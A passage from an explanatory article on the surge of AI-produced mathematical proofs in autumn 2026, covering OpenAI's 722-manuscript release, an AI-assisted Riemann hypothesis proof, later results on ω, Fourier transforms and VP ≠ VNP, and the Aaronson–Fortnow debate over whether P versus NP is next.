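The bound on ω was part of OpenAI's release of 6 October. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that the manuscripts contained solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems, while Quanta Magazine counts 377 results. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, so it published results on roughly 9% of them. The share it solved completely must be lower, since some results are partial.

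One result was the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many practical problems even finding a good approximate answer is extremely hard. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch writes in Computational Complexity's *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in 2006 he expected a proof by 2011. In January 2026 he thought it might take another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came within months.

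Another was the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of Riemann's claim. It says that none of the special points lie in a strip at the edge of the region where they might be. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) quotes the mathematician Alexander Dunn calling the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". The proof relied partly on techniques that Dunn and Maksym Radziwiłł had developed, though mathematicians had expected it to need new concepts.

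Most of these results have a common cause, though so many on one day look like barriers suddenly giving way. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, they all came from one internal model, and the average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, adds that most came from a single prompt to a single agent. A model that can make progress on one open problem in eleven will do so on hundreds if given 4,000, whether or not any proof helps with another.

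The model also took longer than a day to produce its results. Its proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is dated 23 September, and another manuscript is dated 18 September. OpenAI had already said in September that the model had resolved more than 100 open problems, but the company was waiting for advice from a group of mathematicians on how to publish the results. If OpenAI had released each proof when it was ready, the proofs would have come out over a few weeks.

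### November

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that two organisations behind Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, endorsed it the next day. The proof is about 17 million lines of code. *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026) reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to over 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

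In August, Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* had said the hypothesis was "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". That may have been a fair judgement of the method Claude had used, but it was a poor guide to timing, because a proof came about three months later.

Alpöge's work also covers a generalised form of the hypothesis. That result doesn't by itself lower the limit of 246 on prime gaps, because it gives much the same information about remainders that the 1965 theorem already supplied on average.

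Two more October results grew into complete answers on 24 November. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, describes how the computer scientist and his dinner guests watched them arrive. OpenAI proved that ω is exactly 9/4, so nobody can improve on October's bound. It also settled how many steps a Fourier transform needs. This is the calculation that splits a signal into its frequencies, and since the 1960s the best method had taken about N log N steps for N numbers. October's method was very slightly faster. In November OpenAI proved that, in the standard model of such calculations, the true figure is about N times the square root of log N:

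| N | Log N (base 2) | Square root of log N | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| About 1 million | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| About 1 billion | 30 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

The last column ignores constant factors, which could easily wipe out the saving for signals of any practical length.

### Did one proof lead to the next?

Nobody can rerun the autumn without its first results to see whether the later ones would still have followed, so the best evidence for a cascade is a later proof that uses an earlier one. The table lists pairs of results from 2026 where this might have happened.

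| Earlier result | Later result | Time between | What may have passed between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breakdown in the Euler equations | Breakdown in the Navier–Stokes equations | 1 day | News of progress (disputed) |
| A construction in one October manuscript | Two other October manuscripts | Same release | The construction |
| Quasi-Riemann hypothesis | Riemann hypothesis | 45 days | Not known |
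| Upper bound on ω | Matching lower bound | 7 weeks | The number to aim for |
| Anthropic's proof that VP ≠ VNP | OpenAI's proof that VP ≠ VNP | Same day | Perhaps only the decision to publish |

The model's results sometimes built on each other, and the clearest case is one that failed. The day after the October release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. Retraction Watch reports that the error undermined an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two needed. We can't tell from three papers out of 722 how often results depended on each other in this way.

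The ω result may have helped in a different way. Many researchers had believed that ω was 2, so before October there was no particular reason to try to prove a lower bound of 9/4. Afterwards, it was the obvious target. Proving that no faster method exists is usually very different from finding a fast one, so the later proof could have used the earlier answer without using its method.

The link between the two Riemann results is harder to judge. Alpöge says that he steered the search from a simpler mathematical setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and that Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. He had also examined Claude's August result for Anthropic, so he knew that proof well. It is unclear whether he or Claude drew on it or on OpenAI's October proof, and finding out would require reading the 17 million lines.

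Navier–Stokes is the case where news alone may have mattered. These equations describe the flow of fluids, and one of the best-known problems in mathematics is whether their solutions can break down. Gusev and Bernal Neira trace the method to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who studied fluids driven by an irregular outside force. Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, working with AI for about a year, extended it to smooth forces in simpler systems and posted their proofs on 7 September. The next day OpenAI announced that about ten thousand agents had proved in 88 hours that solutions to the full equations can break down under a smooth force.

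Since 88 hours is more than three days, OpenAI can't have started in response to the posted proofs. But Buckmaster says its run began after word of their progress had reached the company. OpenAI says its investigation ruled out any influence from the prompts he had typed into its coding agent. Both could be true, since OpenAI could have heard about the progress without anyone there seeing his prompts. If Buckmaster is right, OpenAI used a lot of computing power on the problem because it had heard that someone else was close to solving it.

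On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP, and OpenAI published its own later that day. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, says the methods look similar. Copying is more plausible here than it was with GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview, because training a model takes a long time but an existing model can attack a new problem in hours. But OpenAI's bound is slightly worse than Anthropic's, which would be odd if it had started from Anthropic's paper. OpenAI's proof also came with computer-checked code, which had taken 17 hours to write and check for Navier–Stokes. OpenAI probably had a proof nearly ready and published it because Anthropic had. The two companies would then have made the discovery independently, much as Maynard and Tao found the same idea separately.

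### Is P versus NP next?

If results arrive in a run because one causes the next, or because a shared ability keeps growing, people may reasonably expect more. Scott Aaronson and Lance Fortnow, two theorists who study what computers can do efficiently, disagree about how much more.

Fortnow explains the P versus NP problem with an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, the blog he shares with Gasarch. Suppose you have to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. Checking a proposed group is easy, but nobody knows how to find one much faster than by trying every group. Tens of thousands of other problems are equivalent to this one, so a fast method for any of them would give a fast method for all. Both men believe that P ≠ NP, meaning that no such method exists, and the question is when someone will prove it.

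On 25 November Aaronson wrote that he felt for the first time that a proof "is not far". Eight days later Fortnow repeated his long-held view that he would not see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

The kind of result matters to Aaronson, not just the number. A proof of P ≠ NP has to show that every possible fast method fails, and proofs of that kind have been very rare. The new result on ω is one, and he had never expected it to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP. The VP ≠ VNP proofs are also of this kind, showing that no reasonably small calculation using only addition and multiplication can compute the permanent, a certain function of a table of numbers. Their last step is diagonalisation, which means building an object that differs from every item on a list. Aaronson thinks this is how they get round a known barrier that rules out a broad class of arguments.

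In Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), Fortnow explains what he thinks is missing. Ordinary computers can do things that calculations limited to adding and multiplying may not be able to do efficiently. The new theorem doesn't imply a version for ordinary logic circuits, and even that version would be weaker than what people need. The two settings can be very different. Deciding whether an algebraic calculation always gives zero is easy using random numbers, but the matching question about simple logic circuits is as hard as finding the 300 friends. He concludes that mathematicians still have no good approach, and compares setting language models on the problem to getting cavemen to work together on reaching the Moon.

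A reader named Patrick replied under Fortnow's post that AI may soon do the equivalent of centuries of mathematical research in months, and asked how anyone could be sure that people would fail over such a long time. Fortnow's past predictions give the objection some support. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he admits that in 2022 he thought AI was a long way from filling in the details of his proofs, and that he "failed to imagine" it finding the proofs itself.

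But people remember the forecasts that AI has overtaken, and about 91% of the problems OpenAI posed by October had produced nothing it published. The formula behind capability indexes, score = σ(C − D), gives a rough idea of what a run of successes implies for a much harder problem. Treat the 4,000 problems as equally difficult, and imagine a better model that makes headway on half of them instead of 9%:

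| Chance of solving a problem now | Chance with the better model |
|---|---|
| 9% | 50% |
| 1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 1% |
| 0.001% | 0.01% |

If P versus NP is on the second row, a couple of improvements of that size would make a proof likely. If it is on the last row, AI could solve hundreds more famous problems first. Both men accept that the results show C rising quickly. They disagree about D, and the results provide much less evidence about that, except those involving the kind of proof P versus NP would need. Aaronson therefore has a reason to give the November lower bounds more weight than all the other results together. Fortnow replies that they are the wrong kind of lower bound, and the dispute depends on whether he is right.

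The results have hardly changed Aaronson's opinion on whether P ≠ NP is true. He lowered his confidence from 97% to 95% when OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a stronger conjecture, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and raised it to 96% after the VP ≠ VNP result. He gives no date for a proof and wonders whether it will take a day, a month or a year. Without a date, he and Fortnow cannot make a bet like the one between Christiano and Yudkowsky. A proof in 2027 would show that Fortnow was wrong, but ten years without one would refute neither man, since Aaronson could still say that a proof was not far off.
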